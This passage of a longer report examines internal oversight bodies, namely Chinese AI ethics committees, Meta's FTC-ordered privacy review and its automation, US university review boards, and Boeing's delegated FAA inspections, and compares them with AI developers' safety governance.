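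Geopolitechs compares the process to the regulation of medicines and medical research, and argues that the expert panels preserve the state's "ultimate supervisory authority". This is convincing for projects that reach a panel. For other projects, including those exempt because of a filing, the company's committee decides, and the state learns about its work mostly from a yearly report.

Chinese academics quoted in the report on Soul are more interested in keeping the rules flexible. Li Ling, an ethicist at Fudan University, argues that rigid regulation cannot keep up with AI and that companies need room for trial and error. Fang Shishi of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences wants companies to solve practical problems first and then turn the solutions into industry standards. Both are outside members of Soul's committee, and neither discusses what would happen if the committee tried to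 stop a product.

The government is still building the system. In May 2026 the industry ministry started a trial in regions that host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). In August the ministry was organising ethics reviews in several cities, Beijing News reported. Global Times' *China's trial guideline on AI ethics contribution to world*, an opinion article in a state newspaper, welcomed the trial as a move from promoting ethical norms to putting them into practice, which suggests that much of the practical work was only beginning.

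The best evidence that the committees have real authority would be a record of how many projects they had refused, changed or stopped, and how often an expert panel had disagreed with them. Companies must report to the government each year on their committees and on listed projects. The 2023 rules call for openness about review systems and procedures but do not require anyone to publish the decisions.

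## Privacy and research review at Facebook and Meta

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, has built internal reviews for research and privacy. It created the research review after an outcry over a 2014 study, although no law required it to. The privacy review operates under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. Since 2020, the privacy review has had an outside assessor and an independent board committee, much like the checks that AI developers promised the White House in 2026.

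### The emotional contagion study

For a week in 2012, Facebook ran an experiment on the news feeds of 689,003 users. It left some positive posts out of one group's feeds and some negative posts out of another's, and counted the emotional words people used in their own posts. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, reported that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive and more negative words themselves. People who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The effects were very small, but the researchers took them as evidence that emotions can spread online without people noticing.

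The users in the Facebook study didn't know they were in an experiment. The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent. After the study caused an outcry, PNAS, the journal that had published it, issued an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* acknowledging questions about whether users had given informed consent and had a chance to opt out.

The main US rules on human research apply to work that federal agencies carry out or pay for. Facebook paid for its own experiment, so the experiment did not need approval from an institutional review board. Two of the researchers had worked on the study at Cornell University, but Cornell's board decided that the study fell outside the university's program because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes.

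In October 2014, Facebook introduced research guidelines, staff training and a review panel of senior researchers and employees from the engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams. Facebook employees Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva later published the first account of the process, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process*. They argued that existing ethical guidelines do not always cover the problems industry researchers face, and that companies should develop their own principles and practices.

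A university review board must include someone from outside the university, and it can stop a covered study. Facebook's panel was made up of employees who applied the company's own criteria, and executives could change its powers at any time. But its members knew the product well and could review studies that the federal rules did not cover.

A review limited to research can miss a lot at a company like Facebook, which constantly adjusts what its users see. A change meant to increase clicks might affect users' moods as much as an experiment meant for a journal. The later privacy review instead starts whenever the company changes how a product handles users' information.

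### From one FTC order to a stricter one

In 2012, the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it or making it public. The company denied wrongdoing but accepted an order that required it to run a comprehensive privacy program and barred it from misleading users. In 2019, the government alleged that Facebook had broken that order, partly by running an inadequate privacy program. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a much more detailed order. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* reports that two commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it did not go far enough.

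The new order took effect in April 2020. The main parts of the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) are:

| Part | What the order requires |
|---|---|
| Product review | Before introducing a new or changed product, service or practice that uses personal information, the company assesses the privacy risks and records its decision |
| Written risk assessment | If the privacy risk is material, staff also describe the data, the risks, the safeguards, and any safeguards they rejected and why |
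| Outside assessor | An independent professional evaluates the program after its first 180 days, then every two years |
| Board committee | Independent directors meet at least four times a year and talk to the assessor without management present |
| Executive certifications | The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the compliance officers certify compliance every quarter and every year |
| Term | 20 years, normally restarting if the government sues over another alleged violation |

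Suppose Meta wants Instagram to suggest friends to teenagers based on their exact location. Before the launch, reviewers must assess the risks, the safeguards and what the app tells its users. Because this is a material change in how the company uses sensitive data, staff must also write a full statement. If they considered and rejected using only the teenager's city, they must explain why. The statement goes to Zuckerberg and the assessor in a quarterly report, along with a list of every other privacy decision from that quarter.

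The reviewers can reject the feature, but the order does not specify when they must do so, and it does not prevent executives from overruling them. Neither the assessor nor the FTC approves products in advance.

The FTC's order protects the reviewers' independence better than it defines their authority. Meta chooses the assessor, but the board committee and an FTC official must approve the choice. Shareholders need two-thirds of the votes to remove a committee member for carrying out the committee's work in good faith. Meta cannot remove the assessor or the chief privacy officer for products without the committee's consent. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group have no such protection.

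The certifications were meant to make Zuckerberg personally accountable. In a statement on the settlement, the FTC's majority warned that false certifications could expose him to civil and criminal penalties (FTC, 2019). But the order lets him rely on his own knowledge, summaries of the reviews and certifications from his staff instead of testing the program himself, so he depends heavily on what other managers tell him.

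### What the assessor could test

The assessor may not base any finding "primarily" on managers' assertions, and each assessment must identify the documents, tests and interviews that support its findings. The assessor might, for example, sample approved products, compare the written reviews with what the software does, and ask the engineers whether they added the promised safeguards. The company must provide all relevant material unless it has a reasonable claim of legal privilege.

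An assessor has to rely partly on management because the company compiles the list of privacy decisions. A product that a team never submitted for review would not appear on that list. The assessor could look for such products in release records, but those also come from the company. The word "primarily" also allows managers' statements to fill gaps in other evidence.

Protiviti, a consulting firm, carried out the first assessment, which covered October 2020 to April 2021. Swift (2021) reported for the news service MLex that Protiviti found "gaps and weaknesses" but also a commitment to building an appropriately comprehensive program. Facebook's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) emphasised that Protiviti had recognised the company's high level of access and cooperation. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, later quoted Protiviti's view that the program needed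 "substantial additional work".

According to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, the released version of the 230-page report did not include the full explanation of the gaps. The FTC could read the assessor's findings, but the public could not tell whether the missing controls were central to the program or minor.

### The FTC's claims and Meta's reply

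In May 2023, the FTC proposed a stricter order, arguing that Meta had failed to establish an effective privacy program. The FTC relied on Protiviti's first report. Its staff believed the weaknesses described there were enough to "present substantial risks to the public", as quoted by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2023). The proposal would have banned Meta from making money from the data of users under 18. It would also have stopped the company from releasing any new or modified product until an assessor confirmed that the privacy program had no material gaps. The existing order does not give the assessor the power to block releases.

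The FTC also alleged that Meta had misled users about two products. According to the FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order*, Facebook promised in 2018 to stop sending users' private information to apps those users had not opened for 90 days, but some apps kept receiving it until June 2020. Coding errors in Messenger Kids, an app for children under 13, let some children talk to people their parents had not approved. Meta fixed the last of these errors in July 2019.

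Both problems ended before October 2020, the deadline for the company's new privacy program. They may have broken the law or the earlier order, but they are weak evidence about whether the new review worked. Protiviti's findings are more relevant, though they covered only the program's first six months.

Meta called the FTC's action a "political stunt", according to JD Supra (2023). In its formal reply, Meta (2024) argued that it had complied with the order, that the FTC had acted just before it could review the first full two-year assessment, and that the FTC had confused gaps with ineffectiveness. Meta has a point about the gaps, because the order requires the assessor to identify any that exist, and even a good program will have some. If regulators treat every gap as a violation, companies will want assessors who find fewer. But the FTC based its claim on the number and seriousness of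 the gaps, and the redactions make that claim hard to check.

Meta then argued that the power to change the order belonged to the federal court that had approved the settlement. A judge disagreed in November 2023, ruling that the court had ordered Meta to pay the penalty and accept the FTC's new order, but that the detailed privacy duties were part of only the FTC's order. Meta appealed.

At a hearing in November 2024, Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican commissioner, questioned why the FTC would respond to a violation by rewriting Meta's 2020 privacy order instead of asking a court to hold the company in contempt (Insurance Journal, 2024). Two months later, as incoming chair, he agreed that the FTC had the authority to reopen the order, but any sanctions might still be years away (Swift, 2025, *US FTC says it has authority to modify Meta 2020 privacy settlement*). On November 12, 2026, Meta's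 lawyer was still telling a federal judge that the court had exclusive control of the settlement (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

### More reviews on more subjects

The privacy review had to become large because the order covers small changes as well as new products. Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) that the company conducts "tens of thousands" of risk and compliance reviews a year. Even 20,000 a year would mean about 80 every working day. The total includes subjects other than privacy, and Protti does not give the number of reviewers, so outsiders cannot tell how much time each review gets.

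Checking the program also became a large job. In 2023, Meta said the current two-year assessment had already taken more than 200,000 audit hours, according to The Dallas Express. That is roughly a year's work for 100 people. Meta says it has also spent billions of dollars on privacy. These figures show that the company took the work seriously enough to fund it, but not how often a review made a product safer.

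By 2025, Meta's reviewers were also considering harm to minors and the spread of false or toxic content. In 2026, the company turned its privacy review into a "Risk Review" that covers privacy, safety, security and other legal duties.

In August 2026, a court approved a settlement between Meta and 29 states over alleged harm to children and teenagers. Meta denied the allegations but agreed to limit teenagers' use of its apps and to accept another independent auditor, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026). Meta and a committee of the states jointly choose the auditor. Meta's legal duties have increased after each major dispute.

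### Automating most of the reviews

According to internal documents described in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), Meta planned in 2025 to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Product teams had previously needed risk assessors' approval to launch. Under the new process, a team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and requirements. The team would then confirm that it had met the requirements before launching. People would review a project only in some cases, such as when it involved new risks or the team wanted more feedback.

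Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, to simplify the process, and keeping human experts for new and complex problems. It also planned to audit the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. The FTC order covers only users' information, so it would not prevent Meta from reducing human review of false content.

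Current and former employees objected that the change gave too much responsibility to the people building the products. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, said that most engineers and product managers are not privacy experts, and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. He also said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. A current employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible". But Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought automation could reduce duplicated work, provided people checked the systems.

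Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed the report and said AI was not making risk decisions, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as making a decision. If experts write the rules and software applies them, people have set the policy, but a particular product might launch without anyone reviewing it.

By March 2026, Meta's AI was filling in documents, finding the relevant requirements and scanning proposals and code for problems. Protti writes that in most cases AI does a "first pass" while experts check for accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact cases. He describes manual processes as "the fallback — not the default". He does not say whether the experts check every result or only a sample, which matters a great deal when there are tens of thousands of reviews.

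### Reviews without enough reviewers

Automating reviews does not necessarily violate the FTC order. The order requires a review before each change but does not require a person to conduct it, and it tells the company to consider more efficient ways to control risk. Meta can therefore meet every legal requirement while greatly reducing the human attention each product gets.

Sorting reviews by risk makes sense because it leaves experts less time on trivial changes and more on features such as those aimed at children. But the sorting then becomes the most important step. If an engineer answers that a feature collects no sensitive data, without realising that its location records could reveal visits to a clinic, the software may apply every rule correctly and still approve the feature. Under the old process, a reviewer might have asked about the records.

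The assessor could look for such mistakes by having experts repeat a sample of automated reviews without seeing the original results. Checking the questionnaires alone would not be enough, because a fully completed questionnaire can still contain wrong answers. The order requires a separate evaluation when Meta changes a safeguard partway through an assessment period, so the assessor has good reason to compare the old process with the new one.

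Meta has faced a similar problem in code review, where engineers check one another's changes to software. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, with AI agents causing most of the growth in code, and that a smaller share of changes got a timely review. Meta built a system that sorts changes by risk and can approve the safer ones automatically. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 into use.

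Engineers later reversed these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. The system selects low-risk changes, so much of that difference would probably have existed anyway. The results are still encouraging for code review. Privacy problems are harder to count this way because a feature that collects too much personal information may work perfectly, so engineers are less likely to notice the problem than they would a crash.

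## Institutional review boards at American universities

A university needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB) to do federally funded research similar to Facebook's 2012 experiment, which Facebook could run without such approval. Federal law has required these boards since 1974, so their history shows how internal review changes after a government makes it compulsory, over a much longer period than any AI rule has covered. Critics of required review often cite IRBs as a warning because small committees of researchers became offices run mostly by compliance staff.

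### From peer committees to the Common Rule

The boards grew out of a practice at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research agency. NIH opened its own research hospital in 1953 and had committees of fellow scientists review some of its studies, especially those on healthy volunteers. Elsewhere, researchers mostly relied on their own judgement. In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, published 22 examples of abuse in medical research. That year, under NIH director James Shannon, the government began requiring committee review at institutions that received its health research grants.

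*Regulating Human Research*, a history of the boards by the sociologist Babb, describes the Tuskegee study, in which researchers told Black men with syphilis that they had "bad blood" and watched the disease progress for decades. The men did not get penicillin even after doctors knew it was a cure. Public outrage led Congress to pass the National Research Act in 1974. The act required boards to review federally funded research on people and created a commission that wrote the Belmont Report. Under the report's principles, researchers should keep risks low and in proportion to the benefits, choose subjects fairly, and make sure subjects take part voluntarily and fully understand the study.

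In 1991 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and other federal departments adopted the same basic regulations, known as the Common Rule. The rule stayed almost unchanged until 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a separate, very similar rule for trials of the products it regulates, whoever pays for them.

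### What a board can refuse

A board must have at least five members, including a scientist, someone whose main interests lie outside science, and someone from outside the institution. One person can fill the last two roles.

Suppose a psychologist wants to test whether a common sleeping pill affects memory. The board reads the research plan, the consent form and the advertisement for volunteers. Kutztown University's *Review of Research* reproduces the rule that lets the board approve the study, demand changes or refuse it. It might ask the psychologist to exclude people who drive at night. The FDA's version of the rule, on eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations, requires a majority of the members present to approve a study at a full meeting.

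A university's president can stop a study that the institutional review board has approved but cannot approve one that the board has refused. This provision, quoted in Cal State East Bay's *Criteria for Approval or Suspension of Research*, gives a board more authority than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has. A board can also suspend a study that is already running.

Boards have been much weaker at overseeing research after they approve it. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Institutional Review Boards* (1998) describes an earlier inquiry into trials of four medical devices, which found problems with the boards' oversight of all four. In one case, researchers implanted a device in three times as many people as the board had allowed. In another, a project continued for six weeks after the board had suspended it. Boards had a strong veto over research plans, but they knew little about what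 researchers did after approval because they seldom checked.

The boards were also not very independent. Most of their members worked for the institution, which gained money and prestige from the research. Some institutions instead used commercial boards, which depended on fees from the companies whose trials they reviewed.

The government enforces the rules through funding. An institution that wants HHS money for research on people must give the government a written assurance that it will follow them. The responsible federal office can restrict that assurance, which can halt federally funded research on people across the institution. A fault in one laboratory, or in the board's own records, can therefore interrupt hundreds of studies that had nothing wrong with them. University administrators have good reason to fear this even if it is unlikely.

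### The crackdown of 1998 to 2001

In June 1998, the inspector general warned that the boards' effectiveness was "in jeopardy". Boards at large institutions were reviewing too much, too quickly and with too little expertise. The investigators had visited six academic health centres and gathered information from about 75 boards. They did not claim to have found widespread harm to subjects. They wanted the government to drop some procedural requirements and regularly evaluate how well boards protected people. The advocacy group Public Citizen thought this too mild, and warned in *Thousands of Human Experimental Subjects at Risk* (1998) that the boards were failing.

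The government responded mainly with enforcement. Its Office for Protection from Research Risks (OPRR), led by Gary Ellis, investigated only one institution on site between April 1997 and May 1998. Between June 1998 and March 2000, it investigated ten on site and reviewed documents from more than 140 others, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Protecting Human Research Subjects* (2000). OPRR made seven institutions suspend some or all of their federally funded research. For four days in May 1999, Duke University's medical centre lost permission to do such research.

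Ellis's office had about 30 employees, but it frightened the research world. Attendance at the main conference for people who work with the boards rose from about 900 to 1,300 in a year, and a 1999 talk listed the ten most common compliance problems and how to avoid them.

Critics of the crackdown say that Ellis punished trivial faults, such as Duke's failure to record whether enough board members had attended meetings. The inspector general thought the faults were substantial. In one case, a board had not examined a study's recruitment plan, which included advice on persuading reluctant people to join. Some people who had refused complained about how often researchers kept contacting them. Both views may be right, since an investigation could find missing minutes and mistreated subjects at the same institution.

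The deaths of two research participants kept up the pressure on universities. Jesse Gelsinger, 18, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in September 1999. In June 2000, a new Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) replaced Ellis's office, and Ellis left. Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, died on June 2, 2001. On July 19, OHRP, by then led by Greg Koski, suspended the university's federally funded research on human subjects.

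The first shutdowns came before the Johns Hopkins death and followed a report about overworked boards that recommended less procedure, so the history is more complicated than a panic over one death. A popular account wrongly dates the death to 1998 and says Ellis shut down one institution after another in response.

The inspector general found that by April 2000 the government had carried out few of the 1998 recommendations apart from the call for more enforcement. Inspections still concentrated on compliance rather than on how researchers treated people. Reform lagged behind enforcement partly because changing the Common Rule required the agreement of all 17 agencies that used it, whereas a single agency could step up its inspections alone. This made an outdated requirement far easier to enforce than to remove. But the agencies could have redesigned their inspections without changing the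 rule, and they had not done so.

### How volunteers gave way to compliance staff

Until the late 1990s, an unpaid professor typically ran a university's review board with the help of one clerical worker. Members took the ethical questions seriously but often paid little attention to the letter of the regulations, an approach Babb calls "approximate compliance". After the shutdowns, institutions adopted the strictest interpretation of the rules and hired people who could apply it. By 2007, more than half of respondents to a survey of the field had at least three full-time staff in their offices. Northwestern University's office grew from two people to 45 in about a decade.

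Besides keeping records, the new staff decided which studies were exempt, told researchers how to revise their applications, and in some cases joined the board and approved lower-risk studies by themselves. Professors still formed the majority on most boards and debated the riskiest research. At Boston College, where Babb had served on the board, the office's staff rather than a professor approved the research for her book.

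Babb traces much of the paperwork to how the government checks compliance. The Office for Human Research Protections had 22 employees to oversee more than 10,000 boards when she visited, so it usually investigated only after hearing of a problem. It had no power to set ethical precedents, so its auditors looked mainly at procedure, such as whether the right people had met, considered the required criteria and followed local policy. An institution had to be able to prove that it had followed procedure for every decision, however harmless the study.

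She contrasts the boards with equal employment opportunity offices. Courts judge those offices, usually in lawsuits, and tend to reward visible good faith, so the offices need fewer records. The audits that Illinois will require will put AI developers in a position closer to that of the boards, although the audits must also cover whether senior safety staff have real power.

The Illinois White Paper, which C. K. Gunsalus and colleagues at the University of Illinois published in 2005, called the same change "mission creep". Boards feared shutdowns and lawsuits, so they reviewed every study as though it might be the one that caused a scandal. The system rewarded them more for complete files than for careful thought about hard cases. Gunsalus and colleagues also blamed two features of the rules and how universities used them.

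Universities often applied federal rules to research that the government did not fund. They could promise to do this for all their research by ticking a box on the assurance form, and many did. Having one procedure for everyone was simpler and looked more principled. But it meant that a sociologist with no grant had to satisfy rules designed around medical experiments, and that a breach in an unfunded study could break the university's promise to the government. Babb found that most of these researchers came under the rules through new interpretations rather than new regulations.

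The definitions were also unclear. The Common Rule covers research meant to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", which might or might not include a historian recording a retired miner's memories or a hospital counting its own infections and sharing the results. An administrator who wrongly exempts such a project risks trouble with the government, but only the researcher suffers if the administrator wrongly sends it to the board.

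Review boards' fear of federal punishment was sometimes reasonable. Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins, helped hospitals in Michigan study whether infections fell when nurses reminded doctors to follow a short safety checklist. The Johns Hopkins board decided that the project did not need full review. The federal Office for Human Research Protections disagreed, and the researchers had to stop collecting data until publicity led the office to relent. Administrators who read about the case would have learned that the government might punish a board for a sensible exemption.

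Professional staff also brought some benefits. Full-time administrators learn the rules and make fewer mistakes, and by the mid-2000s many offices were using templates and software to speed up review. The historian Zachary Schrag, reviewing Babb's book in AAUP's *Outsourcing Ethics*, explains that large institutions accept the arrangement because they would rather pay high but predictable costs than risk losing their federal funding. Small colleges and scholars without grants benefit less. Schrag quotes Babb's observation that a commercial research firm may be "a valued client" while an unfunded anthropologist faces an interrogation.

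### A questionnaire and a pencil

One psychiatrist's account of a study on a hospital ward shows how these habits can stop research that carries almost no risk. Doctors on the ward used a short questionnaire to screen patients for bipolar disorder. The psychiatrist suspected it did not work and wanted to record how often its results matched expert doctors' later diagnoses. Patients would answer the same questions and get the same care as before.

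Because the doctors planned to record the results systematically, the project counted as research and needed the board's approval. The board wanted patients to sign consent forms in pen, but the ward allowed them only pencils, for safety. It also wanted the form to list the risks, although the doctors could not think of any. A colleague found a regulation that let them leave out that part. The board accepted this and let the study start, then reviewed all its projects again and demanded the full form along with 26 other changes.

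By then the team had spent about 50 hours on training, paperwork and argument. The four doctors estimated that they would need hundreds more hours to document their compliance, and gave up. As far as the psychiatrist knew, the hospital went on using the questionnaire without finding out whether it worked.

The regulations did not require most of this. A board can waive consent if a study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm patients' rights, and the research would be impracticable without it. A board might have doubted that the last condition was met, since patients could sign in pencil, but it could also have accepted pencil signatures. The story comes only from the frustrated researcher, who may have left out concerns the board had, such as the privacy of psychiatric records. Even so, a careful reviewer could have resolved privacy concerns in an afternoon.

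### Delay, cost and disagreement between boards

Better evidence comes from studies that needed approval from many boards. Lee Green and colleagues reported in 2006 on an observational study at 43 sites of the Veterans Affairs health system. One board exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 put it through full review, and one refused it as too risky. Staff spent about 4,680 hours over 19 months getting approval. The plan was essentially the same everywhere, so the differences came mostly from the boards. Local conditions can justify some variation, but they hardly justify one board exempting a study from review and another refusing it.

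Disagreement between boards can also weaken protection. The inspector general reported in 1998 that sponsors sometimes looked for a board that would approve their plans, and boards had no right to know whether another had already rejected a study. Britain and France reduce this problem by assigning clinical trials to committees that the government coordinates.

The direct costs are easier to count. Babb cites a 2007 survey in which the median academic medical centre spent $781,224 a year on its board, mostly on salaries. In 2018, the largest commercial board charged $1,864 to review a study and another $1,076 for each principal investigator, with further fees for changes and continuing review. These fees are small compared with the cost of a large drug trial, but an unfunded researcher could not pay them.

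There is much less evidence on whether the boards protect anyone. In 1998, the inspector general found that boards rarely tried to measure this and judged themselves mainly by the complaints and lapses that came to their attention. Babb thinks the system works fairly well for medical subjects, because recent decades seem to have had few major scandals. Schrag replies that "scandal is a matter of opinion". He points to deaths in trials since 2000, and to a dirty, overcrowded testing centre where an executive's spouse owned the board that oversaw the trials.

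### The estimate of lives lost

Simon Whitney, a doctor and lawyer who served on Stanford University's review board, argues in his book *From Oversight to Overkill* that strict review kills far more people than it saves. He found five unexpected deaths caused by research in 25 years, and little sign that such deaths had been more common before the crackdown. He estimates that the boards cost about $100 million a year to run and $1.5 billion in delays and compliance. A widely read review of the book estimated, with low confidence, that delays to research kill between 10,000 and 100,000 Americans a year.

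One of the largest cases behind that figure is ISIS-2, a 1980s international trial of aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase for heart attacks. British doctors could decide how much to tell patients. American patients had to read and sign a four-page form during their heart attack, and most declined. The United States recruited about a hundredth as many patients per capita as Britain. Whitney argues that this delayed the trial by six months and caused about 6,000 deaths.

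The trial's results allow a rough check. The two drugs together cut deaths in the first five weeks from about 13% to 8%, which is one life saved for every 20 patients. For the delay to have caused 6,000 deaths, about 120,000 patients must have missed the treatment. Heart attacks are common enough for this to be possible. But the estimate assumes that doctors adopted the drugs six months later than they otherwise would have, and that nothing else would have persuaded them. An Italian trial had already shown in 1986 that streptokinase saved lives, so some doctors would probably have changed their practice anyway.

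Estimating a yearly total from one trial requires bolder assumptions. Even if the ISIS-2 figure is right, boards would have to cause nearly two delays that deadly every year to kill 10,000 people, and about 17 to kill 100,000. Most trials do not find a treatment that saves one patient in 20, and many find no benefit at all. The review also mentions an Australian analysis that attributed about 60 deaths a year to ethics delays in cancer trials. The United States has roughly 13 times as many people, so the same rate would mean about 800 deaths a year, far fewer than 10,000, though this counts only cancer trials.

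The review also blames boards for tens of thousands of deaths because they blocked trials that would have deliberately infected volunteers with COVID-19. Drug regulators and vaccine makers also had doubts about such trials, so it is hard to know what would have happened if the boards had approved them.

The five deaths are ones that the boards failed to prevent, so they do not show how many people would have died in studies that a board refused or made safer, or that researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal. Whitney's comparison with the years before 1998 is more useful because it tests the stricter system against the looser one. But deaths in research are rare and earlier records are poor, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference.

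Defenders also reject lives saved as the only measure. The Belmont Report does not allow researchers to violate people's rights even for a lifesaving discovery, and the men at Tuskegee would have been wronged even if the study had produced a cure. Whitney describes another defence, which he used to accept, that scientists cannot judge their own research objectively and a committee of thoughtful peers is the best second opinion. However, neither argument requires a board to scrutinise every detail of a questionnaire. Whitney's case is strongest for this kind of research, where review can prevent almost no harm and any delay is a loss. The estimate of at least 10,000 deaths a year is not well supported.

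Whitney wants to return to something like the pre-1998 system. Boards would accept spoken or very brief consent for studies without risk, consent forms would leave out trivial dangers, and the government would step in only when an institution was failing badly. He would also let researchers appeal to a dean or chancellor. That would help researchers who face absurd demands, but it would give the final decision to an official who may want the grant money, a conflict that the present rule avoids.

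### Looser rules since 2017

The boards' history partly fits the ratchet of growing requirements that Jason Crawford, a writer on technological progress, sees in many systems of review. But the government has also removed requirements. The Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) contains the first major revision of the Common Rule, and institutions had to follow most of the changes from January 2019. The revision took oral history and journalism out of the rule's scope and widened the exemptions for low-risk work such as surveys. Boards no longer had to review most minimal-risk studies every year or read grant applications, as the commercial board Advarra explains.

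From January 2020, a federally funded study at several American sites generally needed approval from only one board. This change addressed the kind of disagreement that Green and colleagues had documented. NIH had already adopted a similar policy for the research it funds.

Nobody knows how well the single-board requirement works. Molly Klote, who briefly directed OHRP before the government dismissed her in 2025, told Report on Research Compliance (2025) that many of the revisions rested on expert opinion and that "no one has collected data on any of these". She had arranged for a new staff member to study them. The FDA proposed matching changes in September 2022 but had not finalized them by April 2026, so researchers whose trials fall under both sets of rules still have to reconcile the two.

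The 2017 revision ended the option of extending the federal promise to unfunded research, but the box for that option stayed on the assurance form. OHRP did not announce until June 2025 that it would remove the box. By January 2026 OHRP had not followed up, after losing staff and its director to layoffs and a hiring freeze, according to Report on Research Compliance's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* (2026). HHS had meanwhile dissolved the committee of outside experts that advised the office, and later replaced it.

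OHRP's *February/March Newsletter* (2026) announced a new form to make clear that the regulations apply to research that HHS conducts or supports. Universities may still review all other research under their own policies. Many probably will, since their staff, software and habits are built around a single procedure.

In May 2026, NIH also stopped treating basic experiments on people as clinical trials, though researchers must still follow the other rules on human subjects (Becker's Hospital Review, *NIH updates ‘clinical trial’ definition*, 2026). In November, the agency published a draft policy that would tie independent safety monitoring to a study's risk but require a monitoring plan for all the clinical research NIH supports (Rock-Torcivia, *NIH proposes one safety-monitoring standard for all its clinical research*, 2026).

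HHS is planning a broader change to the Common Rule. Gill (2026), a critic of the administration, pointed to the notice in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*. In it, officials argue that the present framework no longer suits modern research. The plan would redefine "undue influence", the improper pressure that might lead a vulnerable person to take part. This change would do more than cut paperwork, because the ban on such pressure is one of the main protections that followed Tuskegee.

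The same administration has added an internal review for dangerous biology research. A policy dated July 20, 2026 requires institutions with federal life sciences funding to check all their proposed and current research in the field for certain risks, appoint a responsible official and train researchers every year. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) reports that they must also monitor some research that the government does not fund. An institution that breaks the policy can lose its funding, and researchers can become ineligible for up to five years.

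## Company employees who check for the regulator in aviation and banking

American regulators cannot check every part of a new aircraft or every calculation inside a bank, so they rely on company employees for much of this work. Some engineers on Boeing's payroll make official findings for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Banks have employees test financial models that others built, and government examiners can inspect the employees' work. Both arrangements failed in well-documented cases involving the Boeing 737 MAX and a risk model at JPMorgan Chase.

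### How Boeing employees act for the FAA

Congress first let the government delegate some aviation safety work in the 1920s. Under a 2005 rule, a whole company can apply for the power to make findings and issue certificates. Boeing has had this power since 2009. An expert panel explains in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* that the company holds the authorization and that employees called unit members do the delegated work.

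Suppose Boeing's engineers redesign the wiring of a fuel pump and write an analysis to show that the new design meets federal safety rules. A unit member, who also works for Boeing, checks the analysis and decides on the FAA's behalf whether the design complies. In this role, the unit member is legally distinct from Boeing and must follow FAA policy. Boeing has to give unit members enough authority and keep their other duties from interfering with this work. But Boeing still sets their pay and decides whom to furlough.

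Before 2009, the FAA appointed the Boeing engineers who checked on its behalf, and they dealt directly with FAA specialists. Under the new system, Boeing chose and managed these engineers. The FAA kept the power to oversee their unit, to reserve findings for its own engineers, to certify new designs and to withdraw Boeing's authorization.

Delegation saves the government a lot of money and lets it use the knowledge of people who know the aircraft well. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

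### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX on March 8, 2017. The plane was the twelfth version of an aircraft from the 1960s, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed less than five months later, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Regulators grounded the MAX, and the FAA did not let it fly again for about 20 months.

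The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's September 2020 *Final Committee Report* describes the commercial pressure behind the design. Boeing was racing to catch up with a new Airbus model and had promised airlines that 737 pilots would not need simulator training to fly the MAX. It had agreed to take $1 million off the price of each of Southwest Airlines' planes if that training was needed. In 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a unit member agreed.

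The committee found that four unit members also knew about a 2012 simulator test and that none of them told the FAA about it. In the test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds.

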